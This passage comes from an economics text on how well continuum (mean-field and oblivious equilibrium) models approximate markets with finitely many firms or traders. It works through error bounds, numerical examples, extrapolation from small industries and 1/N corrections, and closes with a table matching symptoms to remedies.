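| 0.20, 0.35 | 0.81% | about 0 | 4.2% | 0.3% | 1.9% |
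| 0.40, 0.80 | 3.0% | 0.30% | 21% | 2.1% | 12% |
| 0.50, 1.00 | 6.3% | 0.32% | 19% | 3.3% | 16% |

Weintraub and colleagues conclude that long-run quantities are very close to their exact values when the bound is below 1 percent. This is true of surplus, which is within half a percent in all three industries with a bound that low, but investment is about 4 percent too low in two of them.

Investment is cheap relative to customers' taste for quality in the first three industries and expensive in the last four. Within each group, a larger bound usually goes with larger errors, but the bound predicts the errors poorly across groups. The industry with a bound of 31 percent has an investment error of 2 percent, while the one with a bound of 3 percent has an investment error of 21 percent.

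The true gain doesn't rank the industries correctly either. When investment is expensive, firms invest little, and investing slightly more or less hardly changes a firm's value. A firm can then invest a fifth too little and lose only 0.3 percent of its value. The same problem was extreme in Cournot Example A, where the firms' payoff was almost flat in output. The absolute error is modest, with average investment at 0.133 instead of 0.168. This is acceptable for forecasting surplus but probably not for studying research spending.

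### What a loose bound can show

For many parameter values, the bound was as much as 10 to 20 times the true gain, and it was about 30 times the true gain in one of the ten industries and about 40 times in another. A bound of 10 percent is therefore compatible with a true gain of half a percent, and a large bound alone is not a good reason to reject an oblivious equilibrium.

The simple bound probably becomes looser relative to the true error as markets grow. Suppose a firm must choose its output $q$ before it sees what its $N$ rivals produce, and earns $q(1-q-M)$, where $M$ is their average output. $M$ has mean one third and standard deviation $0.1/\sqrt N$. The firm produces one third and earns one ninth on average. If it could observe $M$ first, it would gain an average of $0.0025/N$. The argument behind the simple bound, applied to outputs of up to one half, gives $0.08/\sqrt N$. With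 100 rivals, the bound is 7.2 percent of profit and the true gain is 0.02 percent. With 10,000 rivals, the bound falls to 0.72 percent of profit, but the ratio of the bound to the true gain rises from about 320 to about 3,200.

An analyst whose upper bound on the gain from deviating is large can also compute a lower bound by simulating any particular deviation, because the best deviation must gain at least as much. A natural choice is a strategy that responds to the number of active rivals as well as the firm's own quality, which adds only one variable to the firm's problem. If the firm gains 3 percent, the oblivious strategy clearly misses something that firms would notice. If it gains 0.1 percent and the upper bound is 5 percent, the gain from the best deviation could lie anywhere between the two, and it makes sense to try a strategy that also responds to the market leader.

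A small bound is little evidence that the error is small in a rare state, such as the aftermath of a merger between the two largest firms, and it doesn't rule out other equilibria. It also holds for only one set of parameters. Researchers who use oblivious equilibrium to estimate a model, as some have for the Korean electric motor industry and the ban on cigarette advertising, solve the model many times with different parameters. They should recompute the bound at the final estimates.

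### Resource markets

The quality-ladder model is unusual in having both a computable bound and an exact benchmark. In markets for exhaustible resources such as oil, each firm owns a reserve, chooses how fast to sell it, and leaves the market when it runs out. According to *Mean Field Game Approach to Production and Exploration of Exhaustible Commodities* (2017), however, the exact equilibrium in these markets is extremely hard to find even for a small number of firms.

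Graber and Mouzouni (2018), in *On Mean Field Games Models for Exhaustible Commodities Trade*, prove that the mean-field strategy is an approximate Nash equilibrium of the Cournot version when $N$ is large. The usual proof doesn't work here because firms disappear at a boundary and affect one another through their current outputs. They use a compactness argument instead, and acknowledge that its main drawback is that it doesn't quantify the error.

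A two-period version of their market gives some idea of the size. Firm $i$ receives a price of $1-q_i-\kappa\bar q_{-i}$, where $\bar q_{-i}$ is the average output of the others. It starts with reserves $x$ and sells whatever is left in the second period. If every firm has something left to sell by then, a firm's best first-period output is

$$\frac{\beta x}{1+\beta}+\frac{1-\beta}{(1+\beta)(2+\kappa)} .$$

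Neither $N$ nor the rivals' reserves appear, so the continuum model is exact here even with two firms. A rival with larger reserves sells more in both periods, which lowers the firm's marginal revenue today and its discounted marginal revenue tomorrow by the same amount, so the firm has no reason to change when it sells.

The error appears once some firms run out early. Let $\beta=0.5$ and $\kappa=1$, and let each firm have reserves of 0.6 or 0.1 with equal probability. Firms with small reserves sell everything in the first period. In the continuum, firms with large reserves sell 0.32 in that period. If one of them could see its rivals' reserves, its profit would rise by about $0.12/(N-1)$ percent, which is 0.013 percent with ten firms. Depletion alone therefore causes little error here, but a longer game with random discoveries could have larger errors.

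Price competition is different. In a continuum, a firm that sets its price and a firm that sets its output face the same problem, because neither can affect the average. With finitely many firms they don't. In the one-period market with unlimited reserves, no costs and $\kappa=1$, the continuum price of one third is exact for every $N$ if firms choose outputs. If they choose prices, the continuum overstates the price by

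$$\frac{1}{3(N-2)},$$

or 4.2 percent with ten firms and 33 percent with three. A firm that cuts its price expects its rivals to keep their prices and lose customers, so it gains more sales than it would if they kept their outputs. A mean-field model that fits both kinds of competition therefore hides a choice that matters when there are few firms.

### Trading games

Some trading games have exact formulas for the equilibrium with any number of traders. *Equilibrium in Functional Stochastic Games with Mean-Field Interaction* (Abi Jaber, Neuman and Voß, 2026) derives them for a broad class of games with quadratic costs, including games in which past trades continue to affect the price. To evaluate the formulas, an analyst can divide the trading period into short steps, which turns the formulas into matrix equations. The paper also shows that the mean-field equilibrium exists under weaker conditions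 than the finite one, so solving the continuum model doesn't prove that the game among ten traders has an equilibrium.

The error is easy to calculate in a simple case. Each of $N$ traders buys an asset that will be worth $\alpha$ more at the end of one unit of time. Buying at speed $u$ costs $\lambda u^2$, and purchases permanently raise the price by $g$ times the average amount bought so far. The traders follow fixed schedules. If $g=2\lambda$, each buys a total of

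$$X_N=\frac{\alpha}{g}\cdot\frac{1-E}{1-E/N},\qquad E=e^{-(1-1/N)} .$$

Total purchases are $0.632\,\alpha/g$ in the continuum model. With ten traders they are $0.619\,\alpha/g$, because each trader knows that its early purchases make its later ones more expensive. The continuum model therefore overstates purchases by 2.2 percent. If all ten follow the continuum schedule, one of them could gain only 0.22 percent by deviating alone.

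*Strategic Index Reconstitution* (Fiechtner and Blanchet, 2026) compares exact and mean-field equilibria in a richer game. Traders guess which shares will join a stock index, buy them before the announcement, and sell them when index funds have to buy. The advantage of the continuum is that traders can follow the mean-field schedule without knowing how many competitors they have or how much those competitors hold. It isn't needed to make the computation feasible, because the equations for the exact equilibrium stay the same size for any number of traders.

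Fiechtner and Blanchet plot average holdings and price impact for 30, 60, 150 and 300 traders. The curves for the larger numbers are close to the mean-field curves, but the paper doesn't give the differences as percentages. The comparison starts at 30 because their existence theorem requires at least that many traders with these parameters, so it doesn't show how accurate the continuum model is for a market of five traders.

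Their theorem separates two sources of error. Let $\pi_n$ be the average belief of the $n$ traders about which shares will join, and $\pi$ the average in the continuum. Holdings and trading speeds differ from their mean-field values by at most a constant times

$$\varepsilon_n=\frac1n+\|\pi_n-\pi\| ,$$

and the deviation gain from the mean-field schedule is at most of order $\varepsilon_n^2$. If the traders' beliefs are a random sample, the second term is of order $1/\sqrt n$ and eventually dominates. With the belief distribution used in the plots, its typical size is $0.13/\sqrt n$. It is smaller than $1/n$ for 30 traders, about equal for 59, and more than twice as large for 300. The plots use a single sample of beliefs, so part of the gap between the curves is chance. Repeating the comparison with several samples, or with samples adjusted to have the right average belief, would separate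 the two effects.

### Sticky prices with few firms in each sector

Macroeconomists usually assume that each sector contains a continuum of firms, although a few brands dominate many retail markets. The assumption affects how strongly monetary policy moves output in their models. Suppose spending and costs rise by 1 percent, but only half of all firms, chosen at random, can change their prices. In the continuum model, these firms raise their prices by 1 percent. The average price and output then each rise by half a percent.

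A firm with a large market share is more cautious about raising its price when its rivals don't, because it would lose market share, face more elastic demand and prefer a smaller markup. Suppose each sector has $N$ firms, and the elasticity of substitution is 10 between products in a sector and 1 between sectors. For small changes, a firm's best price puts a weight of $0.9/N$ on its rivals' average price and the rest on its own cost. If firms don't know which rivals can adjust, output rises by $1/(2-0.9/N)$ percent. The continuum understates this response by $45/N$ percent, or 15 percent with three firms in each sector.

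This example has only one round of price setting. In a longer game, a firm also considers how its price today will affect its rivals' prices later. Simon Mongey studied such a game with two firms in each sector and a fixed cost of changing prices. A monetary shock moved output more than twice as much as in a monopolistically competitive model matched to the same data on price changes. Olivier Wang and Iván Werning likewise found that market concentration substantially increases the effect of monetary policy on output.

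Wang and Werning also separate firms' strategic behaviour from the shape of demand. They change consumers' preferences in the continuum model so that its firms face demand similar to that in the finite market. In the one-period example, this removes the error, because a continuum firm with the same weight on its rivals' prices would choose the same price.

In the table, the rows for three, ten and 100 firms come from the worked examples, and a plus sign means that the continuum model overstates the quantity.

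| Model | Quantity compared | Number of firms or traders | Error of the continuum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource market, firms choose outputs, some run out early | Deviation gain, share of profit | 3, 10, 100 | 0.06%, 0.013%, 0.001% |
| Same demand, firms choose prices, one period | Price | 3, 10, 100 | +33%, +4.2%, +0.34% |
| Trading with permanent price impact | Total purchases | 3, 10, 100 | +7.7%, +2.2%, +0.21% |
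| Trading before a change in a stock index | Average holdings and price impact | 30, 60, 150, 300 | Small for larger numbers, from plots |
| Sticky prices, one round of price setting | Response of output to a monetary shock | 3, 10, 100 per sector | −15%, −4.5%, −0.45% |
| Sticky prices, repeated price setting (Mongey) | Response of output to a monetary shock | 2 per sector | More than −50% |

With ten firms, the errors in prices and quantities are between 2 and 5 percent, and they shrink as $1/N$. With two or three firms, they range from 8 percent to more than 50 percent, depending on how the firms compete. Sticky-price models are the most prone to this error because $N$ is the number of firms in a sector, which can be as low as three even in an economy with a million firms.

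### Extrapolating from small industries

When an analyst can solve a model exactly for a few firms but not for the number in the market, the small cases can show how fast the error shrinks. The procedure is to solve the model for two to eight firms, fit a curve such as

$$X_N = X_\infty+\frac{c}{N}+\frac{d}{N^2},$$

and read off the value for the actual number. It is useful to compare the error at $N$ with the error at $2N$ first. If doubling the number of firms halves the error, the rate is $1/N$. If the error falls to a quarter, the rate is $1/N^2$, and if it falls by only 30 percent, the rate is $1/\sqrt N$.

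The trading example shows how well this can work. In units of $\alpha/g$, total purchases are 0.5983 with four traders and 0.6152 with eight. The continuum value is 0.6321, so the error halves. If the error is exactly proportional to $1/N$, the limit must be

$$2X_8-X_4=0.6321,$$

which matches the continuum to four digits. The same two values predict purchases for 100 traders to within 0.003 percent. An analyst can test the fit by holding back the largest case. Fitting the line to two and four traders predicts 0.6151 for eight, which is almost exactly right.

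The fitted limit is also an independent check on the continuum solution. If the limit is far from the mean-field equilibrium the analyst computed, the finite games may be approaching a different equilibrium, as they do in the game with two standards.

Extrapolation can understate the error in a large market if one source of error masks another in small markets. Suppose a firm's own influence contributes an error of $1/N$ and sampling noise contributes $0.1/\sqrt N$. The total is 0.30 with four firms and 0.16 with eight, so the error seems to fall almost as fast as $1/N$. Extending this trend to 1,000 firms gives 0.0020, but the true error is 0.0042, because sampling noise, a minor part of the error in the small industries, makes up three quarters of it in the large one. If possible, the analyst should therefore solve the small cases twice, with and without random shocks, and extrapolate the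 two errors separately.

Extrapolating from small markets can also overstate the error. In the earlier Cournot market with nearly constant costs, the deviation gain shrinks like $1/N$ up to around 100 firms and like $1/N^2$ beyond that, so a trend fitted to four and eight firms would overstate the gain among 1,000 firms almost eightfold.

Extrapolation amplifies simulation error. If $X_8$ and $X_4$ each have an independent error of 1 percent, the combination $2X_8-X_4$ has an error of about 2.2 percent. In the trading example, this is as large as the difference between ten traders and the continuum. The long-run averages in the four-firm experiments had a precision of 1 percent, which is enough to detect an investment error of 21 percent but not to extrapolate a difference of 1 or 2 percent. Using the same random draws for every $N$ can help, because some of the errors then cancel.

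The small industries also have to be scaled-down versions of the same market, with the number of customers proportional to the number of firms. A cap on quality can distort the results if the leading firm reaches it when there are two firms but not when there are eight. If the model has several equilibria, the solver may jump from one to another as $N$ changes. A sudden break in the values, or a pattern that alternates between odd and even $N$, is a reason to stop extrapolating and look for other equilibria.

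## Correcting a continuum solution for a finite number of firms

Extrapolating from small industries requires exact solutions for several of them. An analyst who has only the continuum solution can often improve it with less work by adding back an effect that the continuum leaves out. The easiest correction takes a few lines of algebra, and the hardest is to solve the finite game itself.

### Putting back each firm's own influence

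In Cournot Example B, a firm's own output is part of the average that lowers its price. The continuum ignores this, so its optimality condition is $1-2q-e\bar q=0$. With $N$ firms the condition has one more term, and when all firms make the same amount it becomes

$$1-(2+e)\,q-\frac{e}{N}\,q=0 .$$

Write $q=q^*+\delta$, where $q^*=1/(2+e)$ is the continuum output. Since $q^*$ solves the condition without the last term, and $\delta/N$ is small enough to drop,

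$$\delta=-\frac{e\,q^*}{N(2+e)}=-\frac{e}{N(2+e)^2}.$$

With $e=1$ and $N=10$, $\delta$ is $-1/90$ and the corrected output is 0.3222. The exact output is 0.3226 and the uncorrected one is 0.3333, so the correction reduces the error from 3.3 percent to 0.1 percent.

In this market it is just as easy to solve the longer condition exactly. The expansion is more useful when the continuum solution came from a long computation. Let $F(q,m)$ be a firm's marginal profit in the continuum when it makes $q$ and the average is $m$, and let $g$ be the change in its profit per unit rise in the average. Then

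$$q_N\approx q^*-\frac{g}{N\,(F_q+F_m)},$$

where the subscripts denote derivatives. Everything on the right comes from the continuum solution, so there is no new equilibrium to find.

In Example A with ten firms, the formula gives a markup of \$1, while the exact markup is 91 cents. This estimate is rough but much closer than the continuum model's markup of zero.

The correction leaves out sampling noise and rivals' reactions, which made up about a third of the full correction in the bank-lending game.

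Weintraub and colleagues think an oblivious equilibrium is probably more accurate than a continuum model in industries with tens of firms, because it already includes each firm's influence on current prices.

### Averaging profit over the possible rivals

In the simulated version of oblivious equilibrium, which Benkard and colleagues define, the modeller replaces profit against the average industry, $\pi(x,\tilde s)$, with

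$$\bar\pi(x)=\mathbb{E}\,\pi(x,s),$$

where $s$ is a random draw from the industry's long-run distribution. A firm still tracks only its own state, but the computer has to work out profits for many different industries.

Suppose profit is a smooth function $h(n)$ of the number of rivals, which has mean $\bar n$ and variance $v$. The expansion used earlier for sampling noise gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,h(n)\approx h(\bar n)+\tfrac12\,h''(\bar n)\,v .$$

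If demand grows with the number of firms, profit depends on the ratio $n/\bar n$, so $h(n)=G(n/\bar n)$ and $h''(\bar n)=G''(1)/\bar n^2$. If the number of rivals is Poisson, its variance is $v=\bar n$, and the two versions differ by $G''(1)/(2\bar n)$, which shrinks as $1/N$.

For example, if a firm and its $n$ rivals share a fixed revenue equally, each gets a fraction $1/(n+1)$. With exactly ten rivals, a firm gets 9.1 percent of the revenue. If the number of rivals is Poisson with a mean of ten, it gets 10 percent on average, because it gains more from having few rivals than it loses from having many. Averaging over the number of rivals therefore raises expected profit by a tenth when the mean is ten, but by only 1 percent when the mean is 100.

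Benkard and colleagues found that averaging usually helped a little in their logit industries with eight firms. In rare cases, it brought the results closer to the exact equilibrium than tracking dominant firms did. In the concrete industry, where averaging overestimated the number of firms, they judged that it did not justify the extra computation.

The overshoot probably occurs because the oblivious industry fluctuates too much. In the exact equilibrium, firms tend to enter when rivals are few and leave when they are many, which keeps the number of firms closer to its mean. Firms in an oblivious equilibrium don't respond to the number of rivals, so $v$ and the correction are both too large. In a small market, an analyst can solve both versions and compare them. A large gap means fluctuations matter, although the exact answer need not lie between the two.

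### The refined mean-field expansion

Even when firms follow fixed rules, the average state of a finite industry can differ from the continuum's. Suppose a share $X$ of firms uses a new production method. A firm without the method adopts it at rate $1+X$, since it can copy the users, and a user abandons it at rate 1. The share then changes on average at the rate

$$(1-X)(1+X)-X=1-X-X^2,$$

which is zero in the continuum when $X$ is 0.618. Gast (2019), in *Mean field approximation for (relatively) small populations*, uses the same equation to describe how information spreads. In the long run, a finite industry satisfies

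$$0=1-\mathbb{E}X-(\mathbb{E}X)^2-\mathrm{Var}(X).$$

The continuum sets the variance to zero. Since the variance is positive in any finite industry, average use must be below 0.618.

Gast and Van Houdt (2018), in *A Refined Mean Field Approximation*, give a general formula for this bias. Let $X$ now list the shares of firms in each state, and let a jump of $\ell/N$ occur at rate $N\beta_\ell(X)$. The average direction of movement, or drift, is $f(x)=\sum_\ell \ell\,\beta_\ell(x)$, and the continuum settles at the point $x^*$ where it is zero. Then

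$$\mathbb{E}X\approx x^*+\frac{V}{N},\qquad V=-A^{-1}\Big(C+\tfrac12\,B[W]\Big),\qquad AW+WA^{\top}+Q=0 .$$

Here $A$ contains the first derivatives of the drift at $x^*$, and $B[W]$ is the sum of the drift's second derivatives there, each multiplied by the corresponding entry of $W$. The matrix $Q=\sum_\ell \ell\ell^{\top}\beta_\ell(x^*)$ measures the size of the random jumps, and $W/N$ is approximately the covariance of the shares. If the drift depends on $N$, $C$ is the limit of $N$ times its difference from the continuum drift; otherwise $C$ is zero.

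In the example, $A=-2.236$, $B=-2$ and $Q=1.236$. The last equation gives $W=0.276$, so $V=-0.124$. With ten firms, the corrected average share is 0.6057 and the exact value is 0.6055. But the share has a standard deviation of about 0.17, so its value at any one date can be far from both.

Gast and Van Houdt test the formula on computer systems. In one test, ten servers are busy 90 percent of the time, and each new job joins the shorter of two queues picked at random. The average queue length is 2.804 in simulations, 2.751 with the correction and 2.353 in the continuum model, so the correction reduces the error from 16 percent to 2 percent. When the servers are busy 95 percent of the time, the error is 25 percent without the correction and 4.5 percent with it. Gast also computes the next term, of order $1/N^2$, which brings the estimate for the 90 percent case to 2.8045.

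The formula can capture differences that disappear in the continuum. If the two queues must be different, the average queue is shorter than if the same queue can be picked twice, by 0.115 in simulations and 0.121 according to the formula. In the continuum, the two rules give the same result because the chance of picking the same queue twice is zero.

The method requires a smooth drift and a single point to which the continuum converges from any starting state. It can fail if the continuum cycles, and it predicts the probability of very long queues poorly. Within these limits, three papers extend it to models closer to industrial economics. *A refined mean field approximation of synchronous discrete-time population models* (2018) covers populations whose members all move at the same time, as firms do in the quality-ladder model. *Mean Field and Refined Mean Field Approximations for Heterogeneous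 Systems* (2021) allows members of the population to differ and shows that the correction reduces the error from order $1/n$ to order $1/n^2$. *Bias and Refinement of Multiscale Mean Field Models* (2022) adds a term for systems in which some variables change much faster than others, as prices often do relative to capacity.

### Letting strategies change too

The refined expansion holds behaviour fixed, but in a game the number of firms also affects what each firm wants to do. In the upgrading game, if ten firms each upgrade with probability one third, the average share that upgrades is exactly one third, so the refined expansion gives no correction. But each firm's own influence lowers the equilibrium probability to 0.310. The first-order approximation is $1/3-2/(9N)$, which gives 0.311 for ten firms.

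If firms' strategies differ from the continuum strategy by order $1/N$, the drift also changes by order $1/N$, and that change belongs in $C$. But the analyst first has to find the change in strategy from the firms' optimisation problem.

*Socio-economic applications of finite state mean field games* (2014) expands the equations for a game among $N+1$ players and collects the terms of order $1/N$. Some of these terms come from random switching between states. Others arise because each rival responds to a distribution that includes the player but leaves out the rival itself. The expansion is formal because it assumes without proof that each player's expected payoff is a smooth function of the shares in each state. The bound of order $1/N$ that Cardaliaguet and colleagues proved doesn't supply the coefficient needed for a correction.

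### Solving the finite game directly

Sometimes the finite game is easy enough to solve that a correction isn't worth deriving. With identical firms, a strategy has to cover only the firm's own state and the number of rivals in each state. For 100 firms, there are 15,150 combinations with three states, which a computer can handle easily, but about 22 million with five. The concrete industry model has seven states per firm and changing demand. Benkard and colleagues report that its exact equilibrium took days to compute with seven firms and months with ten, and was infeasible to compute with twelve.

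Games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs avoid this growth. In the lending game, $N$ is only a parameter in the equation for each bank's strategy, so the game is no harder to solve for ten banks than for a continuum. The equations for finite $N$ can still be more complicated than those in the limit. Abi Jaber and colleagues describe the continuum versions of their equations as considerably simpler, although both games have explicit solutions.

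A direct solution can also cover situations that an approximation theorem leaves out. Fiechtner and Blanchet guarantee that the mean-field trading schedule is nearly optimal when all traders start with no holdings, but they don't claim that it remains so after a trader departs from it. An analyst who wants to know how other traders would respond to one trader's mistake should therefore use the finite equilibrium.

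### Few firms in each of many sectors

Large economies usually have too many firms to solve for directly, but each firm may have only a few close competitors. Atkeson and Burstein (2008), in *Pricing-to-Market, Trade Costs, and International Relative Prices*, model such an economy as a continuum of sectors with a small number of firms in each. A firm takes economy-wide prices and spending as given but accounts for its effect on its own sector. Independent shocks to individual firms can move a sector, but they average out across the economy.

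Let $\rho$ be the elasticity of substitution between products in the same sector and $\eta$ the elasticity between sectors, with $1<\eta<\rho$. When firms choose quantities, Atkeson and Burstein show that a firm with a share $s$ of its sector's sales faces a demand elasticity $\varepsilon$ and sets its price according to

$$\frac1\varepsilon=\frac{1-s}{\rho}+\frac{s}{\eta},\qquad \frac{\text{price}}{\text{marginal cost}}=\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon-1}.$$

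With a continuum of firms in each sector, $s$ is zero and every firm has the same constant markup. The table shows the effect of a finite number of firms for $\rho=10$, $\eta=2$ and equal initial costs. The last two columns give the percentage changes in price when one firm's cost rises by 1 percent.

| Firms in each sector | Markup over cost | Own price | Each rival's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 0.59 | 0.20 |
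| 10 | 16% | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Continuum | 11% | 1 | 0 |

A firm whose cost rises loses market share, so it accepts a smaller markup, while its rivals gain share and raise theirs. Atkeson and Burstein use this mechanism to explain international prices. Between 1985 and 1988, the prices of American manufacturers fell by roughly 40 percent relative to those of foreign manufacturers, but American export prices fell by only 15 percent relative to import prices. With constant markups and no change in trade costs, these two relative prices would have moved together.

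Having few firms per sector does not alone explain the difference. In Atkeson and Burstein's model, the effect disappears if all firms have the same costs and all export, because exporters then compete under similar conditions at home and abroad. The model also takes the number of domestic firms in each sector as given and lets foreign firms enter in order of cost, which they note selects only one of many possible equilibria.

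### Errors that an expansion in 1/N can't repair

An expansion in $1/N$ makes small adjustments to one continuum solution, so it can't help if that solution is the wrong one. In the game with two standards, the mean-field loop may settle at 23 percent of firms on standard A while the finite market approaches 84 percent. With many firms, a correction of order $1/N$ would leave the forecast near 23 percent.

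Noise of order $1/\sqrt N$ can determine which equilibrium a finite game reaches, even when the equilibria are far apart. In the game that Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom study, each player has only independent shocks, but the average of these shocks acts like a small common shock. This helps explain why large finite games select the same equilibria as the continuum game with a common shock that shrinks to zero. An expansion around one equilibrium includes the small fluctuations near it but not the chance of moving to another. A very large $V$ can be a warning sign of a nearby equilibrium, because $A^{-1}$ grows without limit as two equilibria merge.

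Punishment strategies violate the smoothness that the expansion relies on. The expansion assumes that when one firm changes its action, each rival changes its own by order $1/N$, but under a trigger strategy every rival switches to a different action. In Example A, the own-influence correction and any further terms therefore give only the one-period markup, not the much higher one that trigger strategies can sustain.

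A dominant firm poses a difficulty because its influence isn't of order $1/N$. If the analyst models that firm separately, an expansion works well for the fringe. In the earlier market where all firms choose at the same time, the first-order formula for the price is off by only 0.2 percent with ten fringe firms.

### Choosing a remedy

The table matches common symptoms to remedies. If several apply to the same market, the analyst should address the choice of equilibrium, dominant firms and common shocks before adding any correction of order $1/N$.

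| Symptom | Remedy | What the remedy leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Similar firms, but predicted markups are zero or too low | Add each firm's own influence to its optimality condition | Rivals' reactions and sampling noise |
| Profit is strongly curved in the number of rivals, which fluctuates | Average profit over the distribution of rivals | Firms' responses to the actual number; may overcorrect |
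| Behaviour is known, but simulated averages differ from the continuum | Refined mean-field expansion | Changes in strategy, rare outcomes, cycles |
| Identical firms with few states, or quadratic costs and linear dynamics | Solve the finite game directly | Other equilibria, if there are several |
| Many firms in the economy but few in each sector | Continuum of sectors with a few firms in each | Dynamic reactions, unless the model adds them |
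| One firm keeps a large share as the market grows | Model that firm separately | Fluctuations in the fringe |
| Different starting guesses lead to different equilibria | Solve small finite versions to see which one they approach, then correct that one | Chance moves between equilibria |
| All firms have good and bad years together | Let strategies depend on the common shock and its history | Older shocks that firms don't track |
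| Markups far above the one-period level, and rivals can identify a deviator | Model the repeated game | Which of its many equilibria the firms play |
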